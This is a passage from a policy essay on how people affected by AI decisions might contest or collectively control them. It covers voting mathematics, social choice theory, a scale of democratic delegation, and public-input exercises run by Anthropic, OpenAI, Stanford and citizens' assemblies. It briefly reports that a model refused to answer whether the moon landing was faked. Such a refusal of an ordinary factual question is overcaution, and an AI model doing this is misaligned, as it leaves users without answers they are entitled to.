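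The same arithmetic applies to the lender. Let k be the share of wrongly refused applicants who learn enough to object, a the share of those applicants who object, and s the share of objections that succeed. Contestation then corrects k × a × s of wrong refusals. With invented values of 50%, 20% and 80%, that is 8%. An overseer who catches 30% of errors would help more applicants, even though none of them could insist on that help. Raising the success rate to 100% would increase the total only to 10%, while telling every applicant about the score would increase it to 16%. When most people never object, a deployer that wants to correct more errors should usually start by notifying people and making it easy to appeal.

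The people who don't object to a decision may also be those who most need to. ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) warns that profiling is often invisible, and that children, people with precarious finances and people with certain disabilities may be less able to understand or challenge a decision. Complaining to the regulator doesn't guarantee a hearing either. Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026) reports that in June 2026 critics accused the UK regulator of "ignoring" thousands of data protection complaints and threatened it with legal action.

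### Where individual rights run out

Consent protects people only if they can refuse without losing something they need. If every bank requires applicants to accept the same score, anyone who refuses can't get a mortgage, so nearly everyone who needs one will consent. The GDPR requires consent to be freely given, which should exclude the worst cases, but a bank that can't rely on consent can try to use the contract exception instead. For applicants to have a real choice, somebody has to keep an alternative available, such as a human assessment at the same price and roughly the same speed.

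Other harms are too small per person for anyone to contest. Suppose a faulty model adds €10 a year to each of a million loans. A borrower with an 80% chance of success can expect to gain €8 by objecting, which is not worth an afternoon of forms. Nobody objects, and borrowers together lose €10 million a year. Discrimination can also go unnoticed, because a refused applicant sees only her own refusal. The GDPR lets non-profit organisations complain on people's behalf, which spreads the burden of a challenge, but they too need data on outcomes that only the deployer may have.

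Bystanders have the least opportunity to refuse or contest a decision. A cyclist beside a self-driving car, unlike the passenger who agreed to ride in it, has not consented to anything. She receives no notice or decision letter, and if the car passes too close without touching her, she may have nothing to contest. If it hits her, she can sue for compensation, but only after an injury she had no chance to refuse. People face a similar problem in the Joint Committee's example of cameras that scan faces in public without consent, because they can opt out only by staying away from the place.

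An effective opt-out for the cyclist would have to keep the cars off her route, so her choice would also affect everyone who wanted to ride in them there. Whether a city allows the cars on a street or bans them, its decision applies to everyone there.

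## What a vote or a veto gives each affected person

There are two simple ways to give each affected person some power over a decision that applies to everyone, such as whether to allow self-driving cars on a street. Each person could have a veto, so that nothing changes without their agreement, or an equal vote. Giving everyone a veto follows the every-person reading literally, while majority voting is the most familiar form of the collective reading.

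### A veto for every affected person

Suppose the lender may introduce its scoring system only if every applicant agrees. If each of n applicants agrees with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that they all agree is pⁿ. With p = 0.99, that is about 37% for 100 applicants and 0.004% for 1,000. For an even chance of unanimity among 1,000 applicants, each would need to be about 99.93% likely to agree.

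Applicants who trust the same consumer group will tend to accept or refuse together, which makes unanimity more likely than under the formula's assumption of independent decisions. Bargaining makes it less likely. In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of a 1962 book, the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock point out that under unanimity each voter has a monopoly on something essential, their own consent. Any of the 1,000 applicants, even one with no objection to scoring, could refuse until the lender offered her a cheaper loan.

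A veto also favours whatever arrangement is already in place. If credit officers working alone make 50 more errors in 1,000 cases than the scoring system would, one person's veto of the system keeps those extra errors. Yet the applicants whom the officers wrongly refuse never agreed to have officers decide alone either. If the lender already uses the score, an applicant whom it overrates can veto its removal. Buchanan and Tullock argue more generally in *The Rule of Unanimity* that when joint action would benefit people, failing to act leaves them with a cost they could have removed.

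Control by everyone affected avoids these problems if it means only that each person has a choice over their own case, but people can't each have that choice when one decision applies to everyone.

### The chance that one vote decides

Now suppose the applicants vote on scoring and the majority wins. One applicant's vote changes the result only if the others are tied. Let n be the number of other voters, take n to be even, and suppose each is equally likely to vote either way. There are 2ⁿ equally likely patterns of votes, and the number of patterns with exactly n/2 votes on each side is n!/((n/2)!)². The chance of a tie is therefore:

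n! / ((n/2)!)² × 1/2ⁿ

Stirling's approximation says that n! is close to √(2πn) × (n/e)ⁿ for large n. Substituting it for each factorial cancels nearly everything and leaves:

√(2/(πn))

If everyone votes at random, the chance that one person's vote decides the result is 2.5% with 1,000 other voters and 0.08% with a million. With 1,000 others voting, an applicant's own vote raises her chance of getting the result she wants from 50% to about 51.3%, if a coin toss would otherwise settle a tie. Gelman and Katz (2001) proved in *How much does a vote count?* that when everyone votes at random, the average chance of deciding the result is highest under simple majority. That chance would fall if, for example, each of the lender's branches cast all its applicants' votes as a bloc.

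The chance falls quickly when voters lean one way. If each votes for scoring with probability q, the chance of a tie is the previous result multiplied by (4q(1 − q)) to the power n/2. With 1,000 voters, the chance is still 2.1% at q = 0.51, but about 1 in 6,000 at q = 0.55. With a million voters, it is about 1 in 10⁹⁰ even at q = 0.51. *Condorcet's Jury Theorem with Abstention* (2024) states the general result that the chance shrinks in proportion to 1/√n in an even race and exponentially in n with any lean.

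The philosopher Jason Brennan used this model to argue that voting to change the result is pointless. For an election the size of the 2004 US presidential race, with a lean of 50.5%, it puts the chance that one vote changes the result below 1 in 10²⁶⁵⁹. But the model assumes that somebody knows the lean exactly. *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome* (Barnett, 2020) shows that this assumption makes the model overconfident. With 500,000 voters and the same lean, the model gives the trailing candidate less than one chance in a trillion of winning, and no sensible forecaster is that sure about a close race.

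Ord, in *Casting the Decisive Vote*, avoids the problem with a short proof. It assumes that the probabilities of the possible vote shares rise to a single peak and then fall. At least one side of the 50% mark therefore has no peak, and results on that side become no less likely as they approach a tie. With n voters, that side contains about n/2 possible results, and their total probability is at least u, the underdog's chance of winning. A tie is at least as likely as the average result on that side, so its probability is at least 2u/n. If the underdog has a 10% chance of winning, an applicant voting with a million others has at least a 1 in 5 million chance of deciding the result.

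Real elections fit this floor much better than they fit Brennan's figure. Ord mentions Victoria, Australia, where a single vote decided control of the upper house in a 1985 election with 2,461,708 voters. Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, put an average voter's chance of deciding the 2008 US presidential election at 1 in 60 million. The floor gives little assurance when the result is a foregone conclusion. In *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024), Andrew Gelman gives the example of California, where 15 to 20 million people vote for president and a tie is far less likely than 1 in 20 million.

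Barnett argues that a small chance of deciding the outcome can still justify voting, because the number of people who benefit grows with the size of the electorate. Suppose the better lending rule is worth €20 to each of a million applicants, or €20 million in total. A vote with a 1 in 5 million chance of deciding the matter has an expected benefit of €4, or €2 after halving it because the better rule might have won a tied vote anyway. That may be worth two minutes of a public-spirited person's time. But the €2 is spread over all the applicants, so the voter's own share is two millionths of a euro. A vote can therefore be worth casting for other people's sake while giving the voter almost no control over what happens to her.

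### How many people should have to agree

Many rules lie between one decider and unanimity. Buchanan and Tullock compare these rules by adding up two costs that a person can expect under each one, and the best rule is the one with the lowest total. External costs are the harm from decisions that other people make against that person's interests. These costs fall as more people have to agree, and reach zero at unanimity because everyone can block decisions that would harm them. Decision-making costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement. They rise slowly at first, because if one person demands too much, the others can turn to somebody else. They rise steeply near unanimity, when there is nobody else to turn to.

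The table applies this to an imaginary assembly of 100 applicants who decide what data the lender may use. The costs are invented and could be in any unit.

| How many of the 100 must agree | Cost of being overruled | Cost of reaching agreement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 25 | 60 | 4 | 64 |
| 51 | 30 | 12 | 42 |
| 67 | 16 | 20 | 36 |
| 90 | 4 | 60 | 64 |
| 100 | 0 | 300 | 300 |

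Here a two-thirds rule is best. If the decisions could do five times as much harm, perhaps because they involved medical records, the numbers in the second column would be five times as large, and the best of these rules would require 90 people to agree. Buchanan and Tullock likewise expect people to want stricter rules for decisions that could take away their rights or property. An applicant should also compare the total with what she would lose if there were no assembly. If she would lose less than 36 by letting the lender decide alone, she would be better off without any of these rules.

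The "any 1" rule lets any member act for the whole group, which is different from naming one person as the sole decider. Buchanan and Tullock give the example of road repairs. If any resident could order repairs at the town's expense, people would have their own streets repaired and leave everyone else to pay most of the bill. A single roads commissioner would cost the average taxpayer less. The some-human formula allows both arrangements. Spreading control over many people can make things worse for those affected if each person can act without the others' consent.

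Simple majority has no special status in this theory. Buchanan and Tullock think 51% is not much better than 49%, unless one of the costs changes abruptly at the halfway point. There is good reason to think something does change there, because if 40% of the votes were enough, one group could pass a rule allowing postcodes and another could pass a rule forbidding them. A majority is therefore a sensible minimum for a yes-or-no question, though this doesn't show that a bare majority is better than two thirds.

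The theory also assumes that people choose the rule before they know which side they will be on. Applicants from poor districts already know that they will lose a vote on postcodes if most voters live in rich districts. Buchanan and Tullock accept that their analysis has little relevance where society is sharply divided into lasting groups and one of them has a clear advantage from the start. One way to protect a permanent minority is to weight votes by how much each person has at stake. Another is to let each person decide some matters that no vote can override.

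### Sen's liberal paradox

The economist Amartya Sen found a problem with giving individuals the final say over certain matters. Suppose an employer has one place on a trial in which an AI system plans a worker's day. Only two workers, Mia and Omar, are eligible, and the place can stay empty.

Mia distrusts the system and wants nobody to join. If somebody must, she would rather do it herself, because she would report its faults, while Omar would praise it and the employer might then impose it on everyone. Omar likes the system and would enjoy using it. He would be even happier if Mia joined, because he thinks using it would win her over.

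| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | Nobody joins | Mia joins | Omar joins |
| Omar | Mia joins | Omar joins | Nobody joins |

If each worker has the final word on whether the system plans their own day, Mia chooses "nobody joins" over "Mia joins". Omar chooses "Omar joins" over "nobody joins", so Omar joins. Yet both would prefer Mia to join rather than Omar. If the employer overrides their choices to give them what they both prefer, Mia loses the final word over her own day.

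Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, proved that no rule for making collective choices can meet three conditions at once. The rule must work whatever preferences people have. If everyone prefers one option to another, it must not choose the less preferred one. And it must give at least two people the final word on at least one pair of options each.

One way out is to deny that people will have such preferences. The paradox arises only when people care about choices that belong to somebody else, and Sen hoped that they might learn to respect each other's personal choices. But if Omar's praise leads the employer to impose the system, his choice will affect Mia, so it is debatable whether the matter is his alone. In *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* (2004), Christian List argues that Pettit's account of freedom as non-domination faces a version of the same paradox,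 and that restricting preferences does not easily solve it. That seems right, since Pettit does not count a choice as free if it depends on other people's tolerance.

A second way out is to drop the condition about unanimous preferences. Mia and Omar both prefer that she join, but Omar prefers it because he wants to change her mind, and perhaps that reason should carry no weight against her right to refuse. Sen favoured limiting the condition in cases like this.

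People can also trade their rights. Mia could promise to join if Omar promises not to, and both would be better off. Mia's promise would need enforcing, because once Omar has stood aside, she would do best to withdraw. Sometimes the order of choice makes a promise unnecessary. If Mia chooses first, knowing that Omar will take the place if she doesn't, she will take it.

Nozick rejected the idea that rights should rank the options. In his view, people exercise their rights first, which settles some facts about the world, and any collective choice is among the options that remain. Omar joins because he chose to, and nobody has the authority to undo that just because both would have preferred something else. This keeps individual control intact but requires accepting results that everyone involved would change.

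### What a group controls and its members do not

A voter with a 1 in 5 million chance of deciding the result hardly controls it. Some philosophers conclude that democracy cannot give anyone authorship of public decisions. Lovett and Zuehl, in *The Possibility of Democratic Autonomy*, reply that people can jointly author something that none of them controls.

Suppose 1,001 applicants vote by 601 to 400 to keep postcodes out of the score. The majority controlled the result as a group, because the score would have included postcodes if 101 of them had switched sides. But no individual member controlled it, because the result would have been the same if only one of them had switched.

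For Lovett and Zuehl, people jointly author a result when it comes about because of an intention they share, so happening to vote the same way is not enough. The members of a group share an intention when each aims for the group to do something together, their plans for contributing fit together, and most would do their part only if enough others seemed ready to do theirs. For example, two people jointly author the new color of their house when they decide to paint it blue and each paints half.

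Lovett and Zuehl respond to the objection that one author among millions has a negligible share. They argue that what matters is how much influence people had jointly with those who shared their intention, and that this need not shrink as the group grows. This is a good answer for someone who wants to take part in governing, but it does less for a loan applicant who wants protection from a wrong refusal, because being a joint author of the lending rule won't get her the loan.

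The 400 who lost did not author the ban on postcodes. Lovett and Zuehl accept this, and also that persistent minorities have less self-government than other people. Those who lose one vote may still win others, or share in wider decisions, such as a rule that the lender must explain every refusal, but people who lose every time have little reason to regard the group's control as their own.

People can also approve of a decision without having authored it. The soldiers who helped to liberate France presumably shared their generals' goal, but they could not have organised themselves to invade somewhere else, so Lovett and Zuehl do not count them as self-governing. By the same reasoning, applicants do not control a scoring system just because 90% of them approve of it in a survey. They would need to be able to organise against the system, and the lender would have to stop using it if enough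 of them voted against it. A vote between two nearly identical scores would not give them much control, since the options must differ in ways that matter to the voters.

Lovett and Zuehl test their view on an imaginary algorithm, created by a reliable deity, that takes in a society's current conditions and produces perfectly just laws. If it replaced the legislature, nobody would have power over anybody else and the laws would be better. They agree that a very unjust society would have weighty reasons to make the change, but think citizens would still lose something valuable, because the laws would no longer express what they had jointly decided.

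They have similar doubts about choosing a legislature by lottery, because only a tiny fraction of citizens could serve in it and everyone else's wishes would no longer influence policy. A small panel of randomly chosen applicants might make better rules for the lender than a mass vote would, but on this view only the panel's members would have authored them.

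## Letting the affected people decide together

A mass vote on the lender's scoring system would mostly count opinions that applicants formed before they knew much about it. In other collective processes, an organiser recruits a smaller group, informs its members, and lets them discuss or vote on proposals. Somebody then turns the result into rules for the system. AI companies and governments have run several such processes since 2023. Many participants took the work seriously and made sensible proposals, but they didn't decide anything if the organiser was free to ignore those proposals.

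### The Democracy Levels

In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) propose a scale for how much decision-making power an organisation has handed to a democratic process. They modelled it on the levels of autonomy for self-driving cars, in which control passes from the driver to the car in steps. The table applies their scale to the lender's choice of what data its score may use.

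| Level | What the public does | What this would mean at the lender |
|---|---|---|
| 0, unilateral | Nothing formal | The directors choose the data |
| 1, informing | Makes recommendations when the organisation asks for them | A panel of applicants advises against postcodes, and the directors decide what to do about it |
| 2, specifying | Writes a decision that takes effect unless the organisation amends or vetoes it in a way it fixed beforehand | The panel writes the list of permitted data, which the directors can veto only on published grounds |
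| 3, binding | Makes a decision that the organisation can't veto if it is feasible and within the agreed remit | The panel's list takes effect whether or not the directors like it |
| 4, initiating | Makes binding decisions whenever a set condition is met | Any plan to use a new kind of data triggers a panel |
| 5, metagovernance | Decides when and how such processes take place | Bodies that check one another can change what triggers a panel and how it chooses its members |

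The simplest way to place a process on the scale is to ask what the organisation can do if it dislikes the result. If it can shelve the result, the process is at level 1, however many people took part. If it can refuse only by a procedure it set in advance, the process is at level 2. If it can't refuse at all, the process is at level 3 or higher. The top two levels depend on who can start a process. A lender that must obey its panel could still avoid convening one, which level 4 prevents.

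One organisation can be at several levels at once. Meta's Oversight Board reviews the company's decisions about what people may post. Ovadya and colleagues place its regular, binding rulings on individual posts at level 4, but its advice on general policy doesn't bind Meta, so that is only at level 1. Meta didn't design the board to be representative of the public. A high level therefore shows that an organisation has handed over power, but not necessarily to the people affected.

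For this reason Ovadya and colleagues assess the quality of a process separately. They ask, for example, whether the participants represent the relevant population, understand the issue and have time to deliberate, and whether outsiders can check what happened. They warn that an organisation that binds itself to a poor process may have to carry out a poor decision. They think the case for handing over power is strongest when a decision greatly affects other people who can't easily opt out. In the lender's case, these people would include families who need a mortgage in a town where every bank uses the same score.

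The collective reading requires the affected people to decide. Level 1 therefore does not satisfy it, but level 3 does if the participants are the affected people or fairly represent them. Level 2 is harder to judge, because if the organisation vetoes every decision, the public has no more power than it would by giving advice.

### Anthropic's public constitution

The best-known early exercise took place in 2023, when Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked members of the public to write principles for a language model. Anthropic was already training its models with Constitutional AI, a method in which a written list of principles, the "constitution", guides the choice between possible responses. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) describe in *Collective Constitutional AI* how they replaced the company's list with one from the public.

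A survey firm recruited a sample of 1,002 American adults that matched the population by age, gender, income and region. The researchers excluded people who had not read or talked about generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. Participants received instructions and 21 sample statements, seven of which drew on Anthropic's existing constitution. They then used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements. After 30 votes they could add statements of their own for others to vote on.

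The participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicate, nonsensical, offensive and irrelevant statements, which left 275. They counted "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because the model had no way to report anything.

To choose among the rest, the researchers did not simply take the most popular statements. Software sorted the participants into two groups, A and B, according to how they had voted. Each statement s then received a score for "group-aware consensus":

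P(agree | A, s) × P(agree | B, s)

Each factor is the estimated probability that a random member of the group agrees with the statement. Suppose A contains 80% of the participants. If 95% of A and 40% of B agree with a statement, it has the support of 84% of all participants but scores 0.38. If 86% of each group agree with a statement, it scores 0.74. Only the second statement would have entered the constitution, because the researchers set the cut-off at about 0.72. They chose that level to get 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own list.

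This rule gives each opinion group something close to a veto, which protects a minority from a majority that always outvotes it. But it also discards the questions on which people disagree, and those may be the ones that most need a public decision. The groups also aren't necessarily the ones with the most at stake. If blind people vote much like everyone else on most statements, the software won't put them in a group of their own, and the sighted majority can outvote them on the few statements that matter most to them.

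The researchers then merged similar statements and turned them into instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, and kept everything else the same.

About half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public one put more weight on objectivity and on making answers accessible, including to people with disabilities. The model trained on it showed less bias than the other model in all nine social categories of a standard test and did equally well in language and mathematics. It was also more likely to answer factual questions that some people find controversial. When someone asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

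The model trained on public input reflected Americans' political opinions slightly less well than the other model, across the whole political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often. If so, the result fits what many participants asked for, which was an impartial model rather than one that shared their views.

Anthropic built the model for research, but according to Ovadya and colleagues, the company later used one of the public's principles to train a model it released. They describe the exercise as a move from level 0 to level 1. The exercise could have reached level 2 if Anthropic had decided beforehand how it would edit, accept or reject the results, and level 3 if it had promised to adopt them.

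Asking more people would not have raised the level. Anthropic (2026) later surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans, about fifty times as many people, on their hopes and fears for AI, but the respondents did not make a decision.

### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

OpenAI publishes a document, the Model Spec, that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports how the company compared this document with the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. About a third lived in the United States, and all participants had to be able to read English.

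Each participant looked at 5 to 20 prompts, chosen because people might reasonably disagree about the best answer. For each prompt, they ranked four possible responses and explained their ranking. They did not read the Model Spec or vote on its rules. OpenAI had a model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. This figure may overstate how well the Model Spec matches people's preferences, because OpenAI had earlier trained the ranking model on data about human preferences. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

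OpenAI then had to infer rules from the rankings. In one method, a model proposed changes to the Model Spec and tested whether they would bring its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes. The researcher noticed things the model missed, such as signs that participants would want an AI to recognise indirect hints of suicidal intent, but this method would not work for many more participants. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the final proposals expressed what they meant.

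OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which proposals to adopt. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that OpenAI clarified its guidance on political content but did not adopt proposals to allow erotica or political content tailored to particular audiences.

OpenAI had a good reason not to adopt the participants' rankings directly. The participants compared responses to one prompt at a time, so they may not have considered what would happen if somebody used a model to send tailored propaganda to millions of voters. But that is at least as good a reason to brief participants on such risks and give them time to discuss them as it is to leave the decision to OpenAI's staff.

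OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes collective alignment as a feedback mechanism to "help keep humanity in control of how AI is used". Feedback that a company may set aside gives humanity very weak control. The participants also had less influence over the agenda than those in the earlier exercise, who could at least write their own statements.

### Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls

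In a citizens' assembly, randomly selected people study an issue over several sessions and agree on recommendations. *Democratizing AI Governance* (Ter-Minassian, 2025) uses a well-documented French assembly on climate policy as a model for AI. In 2019, France selected 150 people by lot to reflect the population's mix of age, gender, education, occupation and place of residence. The organisers paid them and compensated those who lost income from work. Over seven sessions across several months, the members heard from experts, debated in groups on subjects such as transport and housing, and drafted 149 proposals.

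The French president had promised to submit the proposals "without a filter" to a referendum, a parliamentary vote or direct implementation. Most never took effect in their original form, and the resulting 2021 law weakened several of the main ones. The process ended up at level 1, although the promise had sounded like level 2 or 3. Some assembly members felt that experts were steering them, and activists lobbied members near the venue. Ter-Minassian still sees the 149 proposals as evidence that ordinary citizens can handle a complex subject.

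Deliberative polling is a shorter method that keeps the random sample, the balanced information and the discussion, but ends in a survey instead of joint recommendations. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll on proposals in Colorado's AI law, which regulates decision-making algorithms much like the lender's. Of the 254 participants, 52 came from Colorado and the rest from across the country. A national sample makes sense for learning what Americans think about such laws, but most of the participants would not live under this one.

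A larger poll, on AI agents, followed in November 2025. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft took part in the project. The 503 participants came from nationally representative samples of the United States and India. Academics and non-profit organisations checked the briefing materials for balance. Participants questioned experts and talked in small groups online.

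They favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of medical and financial ones. They became more open to the riskier uses with safeguards, such as requiring the user to approve an action before the agent completes it. They also wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent, and preferred agents to ask about cultural norms rather than guess.

Participants can decide how much risk to accept, but they need a briefing with good evidence to judge which safeguards would reduce it. User approval, for example, can fail as a safeguard, since most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command from Claude Code. Approval may work better for rare, important actions, such as a large payment, than for frequent small ones.

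Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) calls the exercise a "public consultation". It lists the participants' preferences but names no product or policy that changed as a result. The Stanford lab has announced a second forum for 2026 with more companies.

The newest exercise is an assembly in Brussels, where about 65 residents meet in autumn 2026 to discuss how the region can make its digital technology responsible and sustainable (Hannaert, 2026, *FARI participe à la quatrième Assemblée citoyenne pour le climat de Bruxelles*). The regional government and its environment agency organise the assembly. Experts from FARI, a Brussels institute for AI research, advise the members and help analyse their proposals, which go to the regional government as recommendations. The subject is broader than AI, but the members live in the region whose policy they are discussing.

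The table places these exercises on the scale. Ovadya and colleagues made the first placement themselves, and the others apply their criteria.

| Exercise | How well the participants matched the people affected | Who had the final word | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | Americans who had heard of generative AI, although Anthropic has users in many countries | Anthropic | 0 moving to 1 |
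| Public input on the Model Spec, 2025 | People in 19 countries, but only those who could read English | OpenAI's internal reviewers | 1 |
| Deliberation on Colorado's law, 2025 | About a fifth lived in Colorado | Legislators | 1 |
| Forum on AI agents, 2025 | Representative of two countries, although agents will affect people in many others | Each company | 1 |
| Brussels assembly, 2026 | Residents of the region concerned | The regional government | 1 |

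In September 2026, the political scientist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, made a more ambitious proposal in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026). They want a citizens' assembly that represents all of humanity, independent of AI companies and governments, to help set the pace of frontier AI. They think companies and countries would prefer to slow down together but fear that their rivals will race ahead. Each therefore needs assurance, from a source they all trust, that the others are keeping to an agreement to slow down. Evaluators whom the companies engage and who apply the companies' own risk thresholds can't provide that assurance.

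An independent assembly might earn that trust more easily. But it would have no army, courts or budget to make a government comply, so it would start at level 1. It could move higher only if the most powerful states agreed in advance to follow its decisions, and those states now fear slowing down.

### An unused power to change the result

None of these exercises let participants impose a decision, so they can't show how people respond when they have that power. A small 2019 experiment by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues, described in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization* (Wielinga and Buijsman, 2024), comes closer. An algorithm followed fixed rules to divide goods among the members of a group, and Lee's team tested what would make people think the division was fair.

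Explaining the rules did not help, although many participants understood them. In another condition, the members of each group could try out different allocations, discuss them and depart from the algorithm's recommendation. This made the process seem significantly fairer to them, even though 80% of the groups changed nothing.

One interpretation is that people found the process fairer, whatever the result, because they could speak and others had to take their views into account. Another is that they accepted the process because, after trying the alternatives, they saw that the algorithm's allocation was the best available. Wielinga and Buijsman favour the first interpretation but admit that the second is possible.

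The experiment can't show which interpretation is right because the groups received the chance to compare, the discussion and the power to decide together. A further experiment could show some groups the alternatives without letting them choose, and let others choose without showing them how the alternatives would turn out. If the groups that couldn't choose found the process just as fair, the second interpretation would be more plausible.

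On either interpretation, the groups that changed nothing still had control, because the goods would have gone to different people if the groups had wanted that. The participants were exactly the people the decision affected, and nobody could overrule them, so this was a small-scale process at level 3.

But the finding could also tempt a deployer to offer a power it expects nobody to use. The lender could let a panel choose between three versions of the score that all suit it, and might gain much of the same goodwill. A rise in perceived fairness is therefore poor evidence that a process is fair. An auditor should check what would have happened if the panel had wanted something else.

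### Society in the loop

In 2018 the computer scientist Iyad Rahwan proposed extending the idea of a human in the loop to a "society in the loop", building the values of society as a whole into the algorithms that govern it. This would include far more people than could sit on a panel. One method is to collect people's preferences and combine them by a formula. Another is to program the system to choose as though it were behind a "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment from the philosopher John Rawls in which people choose rules without knowing what position they will have in society.

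The lender could ask thousands of applicants how many bad loans they would accept to prevent one wrongful refusal. It would combine their answers to set the cut-off. Every applicant who answered would then have some influence on the system's objective, which only the directors control now.

Wielinga and Buijsman object that adding up preferences isn't the same as letting people take part. In their view, a majority can decide what counts as fair while a minority never gets to explain what is wrong with that decision. The veil of ignorance involves the public even less, because a designer can imagine what people would choose without asking anyone.

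The result also depends a good deal on the formula. Suppose five applicants answer 1, 1, 2, 5 and 21. The median is 2 and the average is 6, so the lender would set a much more generous cut-off if it used the average. Whoever picked the formula therefore settled the result, even though the applicants supplied the numbers. Whoever wrote the question had already excluded other issues, such as whether to use postcodes at all.

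In Rahwan's defence, a survey can reach people who are too busy or too ill to attend an assembly, and the lender can repeat it every year. Assemblies and online votes also need some rule for combining opinions, as the public constitution did. The objection is strongest when people can only answer questions that someone else wrote. It would be much weaker if applicants could also propose questions, see how each formula would change the result and reject the formula they disliked.

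### The dispute over democratising AI

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich doubts that AI needs new democratic processes. In his 2023 paper *Against "Democratizing AI"*, he considers proposals to govern AI democratically in ways that go beyond existing public institutions and companies' usual practices. Wielinga and Buijsman describe his objections and reply to them.

Himmelreich thinks the proposals don't fit the problem that motivates them. People often call for democracy in AI after an injustice, such as hiring software that discriminates against women, but a democratic process may not remove the injustice. Wielinga and Buijsman answer that a democratic process probably would help if it represented oppressed groups effectively. The public constitution gives their answer a little support, since it led to a less biased model. But Anthropic's staff could have written the same principles,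 so the result shows that the principles were good without showing that only the public could have found them.

Himmelreich is clearly right to object to simple majority voting, which would let rich districts outvote poor ones on postcodes. Wielinga and Buijsman don't defend it either, and want special representation for groups that would otherwise have little influence. The two sides still disagree about whether such representation works, and neither has much direct evidence.

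He also argues that new processes are redundant, because democracies already have institutions for governing AI. In his view, an algorithm affects people as part of some organisation, such as a bank or a welfare office, that the law already regulates. Wielinga and Buijsman reply that search engines and social networks have their enormous influence only because of their algorithms. They add that laws leave many important choices open. For example, a law requiring AI-generated text to carry a watermark would not mean that the public had agreed to let companies replace their translators with software that complies.

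This reply shows that gaps exist, but parliament could fill some of them by passing more specific laws. Wielinga and Buijsman accept that nothing more is needed in principle when a democratic law explicitly allows a use of AI and lawmakers have properly considered the affected groups. The case for a new process is therefore stronger when parliament has no time for the details, or when the affected people can't vote, as with visa applicants.

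Himmelreich's remaining objection is that participation takes resources. The people whom AI treats worst are often short of time, money and useful connections, so others will take part in their place, and this "taints the democratic process". Wielinga and Buijsman take this seriously and also warn that a company might use a committee of affected people as unpaid consultants, whose advice mainly helps the company launch its product with less trouble.

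They suggest paying participants and asking them more often about whether and how to use a system than about how to design it. Deciding on a system's use gives participants some control over the organisation, while those who help design it may simply be working for the organisation. Some people can't take part, for example because they are too ill to work, so decision-makers would have to learn about their needs in other ways.

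Wielinga and Buijsman also give a positive argument for democratic processes. They hold that affected people should have a say even if it doesn't improve the outcome, because having a say is part of being treated as equals. They draw on the philosopher Iris Marion Young, who held that people are dominated if others can set the conditions of their actions and they have no power in return. A lender that never made a mistake would still dominate its applicants in this sense. Wielinga and Buijsman also cite studies of courts in which people cared whether the judge listened to them, not only whether they won.

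The argument is harder to accept when giving affected people a say makes the outcome worse. Suppose a panel of applicants changes the rules, and wrongful refusals rise from 100 to 110 a year. Ten more people lose a loan they could have repaid, and they may well think that somebody else's seat on a panel doesn't justify their loss. Wielinga and Buijsman state that a fair procedure can sometimes outweigh the best outcome, but they give no rule for when. Their argument is most persuasive when people disagree about what the best outcome is, such as how many defaults are worth accepting to prevent one wrongful refusal, because nobody can then say that the panel made things worse without taking a side.

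Another difficulty is how few people take part. The United States has roughly 260 million adults, so an American's chance of joining the group that wrote the public constitution was about 1 in 260,000. If equal standing requires a say, nearly everyone was denied equal standing. A defender can reply that an equal chance of selection also treats people as equals, but Lovett and Zuehl's doubt about choosing a legislature by lottery applies here too, because people who aren't selected have no influence on the result. The argument from equal standing therefore supports a say for the clients of one welfare office, or the workers in one warehouse, better than it supports a panel of a thousand for a model that hundreds of millions of people use.

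Wielinga and Buijsman require decision-makers to give the participants' views due weight, so the claim that a say matters whatever the outcome doesn't excuse listening politely and then doing nothing. The participants must be able to change the outcome, even if they don't have to improve it. A level 1 process can meet this condition if the organisation really does consider what people tell it, but the participants can't force it to.

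### Signs that a process has failed

Researchers from McGill University, writing in Stuff, use the term "participation-washing" for processes that appear to give the public a voice but give it no power. They report that organisers typically bring the public in late, ask narrow questions and keep control of the outcome. Outsiders can see most of this if they know what to ask for.

| Sign of failure | What to check | An example |
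|---|---|---|
| Consultation after the decision | Whether the organisation had already bought or released the system, and whether participants could have said no to it | Companies were already deploying AI agents while the 2025 forum discussed them |
| An unrepresentative panel | Who is missing when one compares the panel with the list of affected people, and not just with the general population | The public constitution excluded people who had never read or talked about generative AI |
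| No duty to respond | Whether the organisation must give reasons, by a fixed date, for each proposal it rejects | The French president's promise did not stop the government from weakening the assembly's proposals |
| Too great a burden on participants | Pay, childcare, travel, the hours required, and whether the organiser keeps asking the same few people | Groups with little money struggle to take part in writing technical standards |

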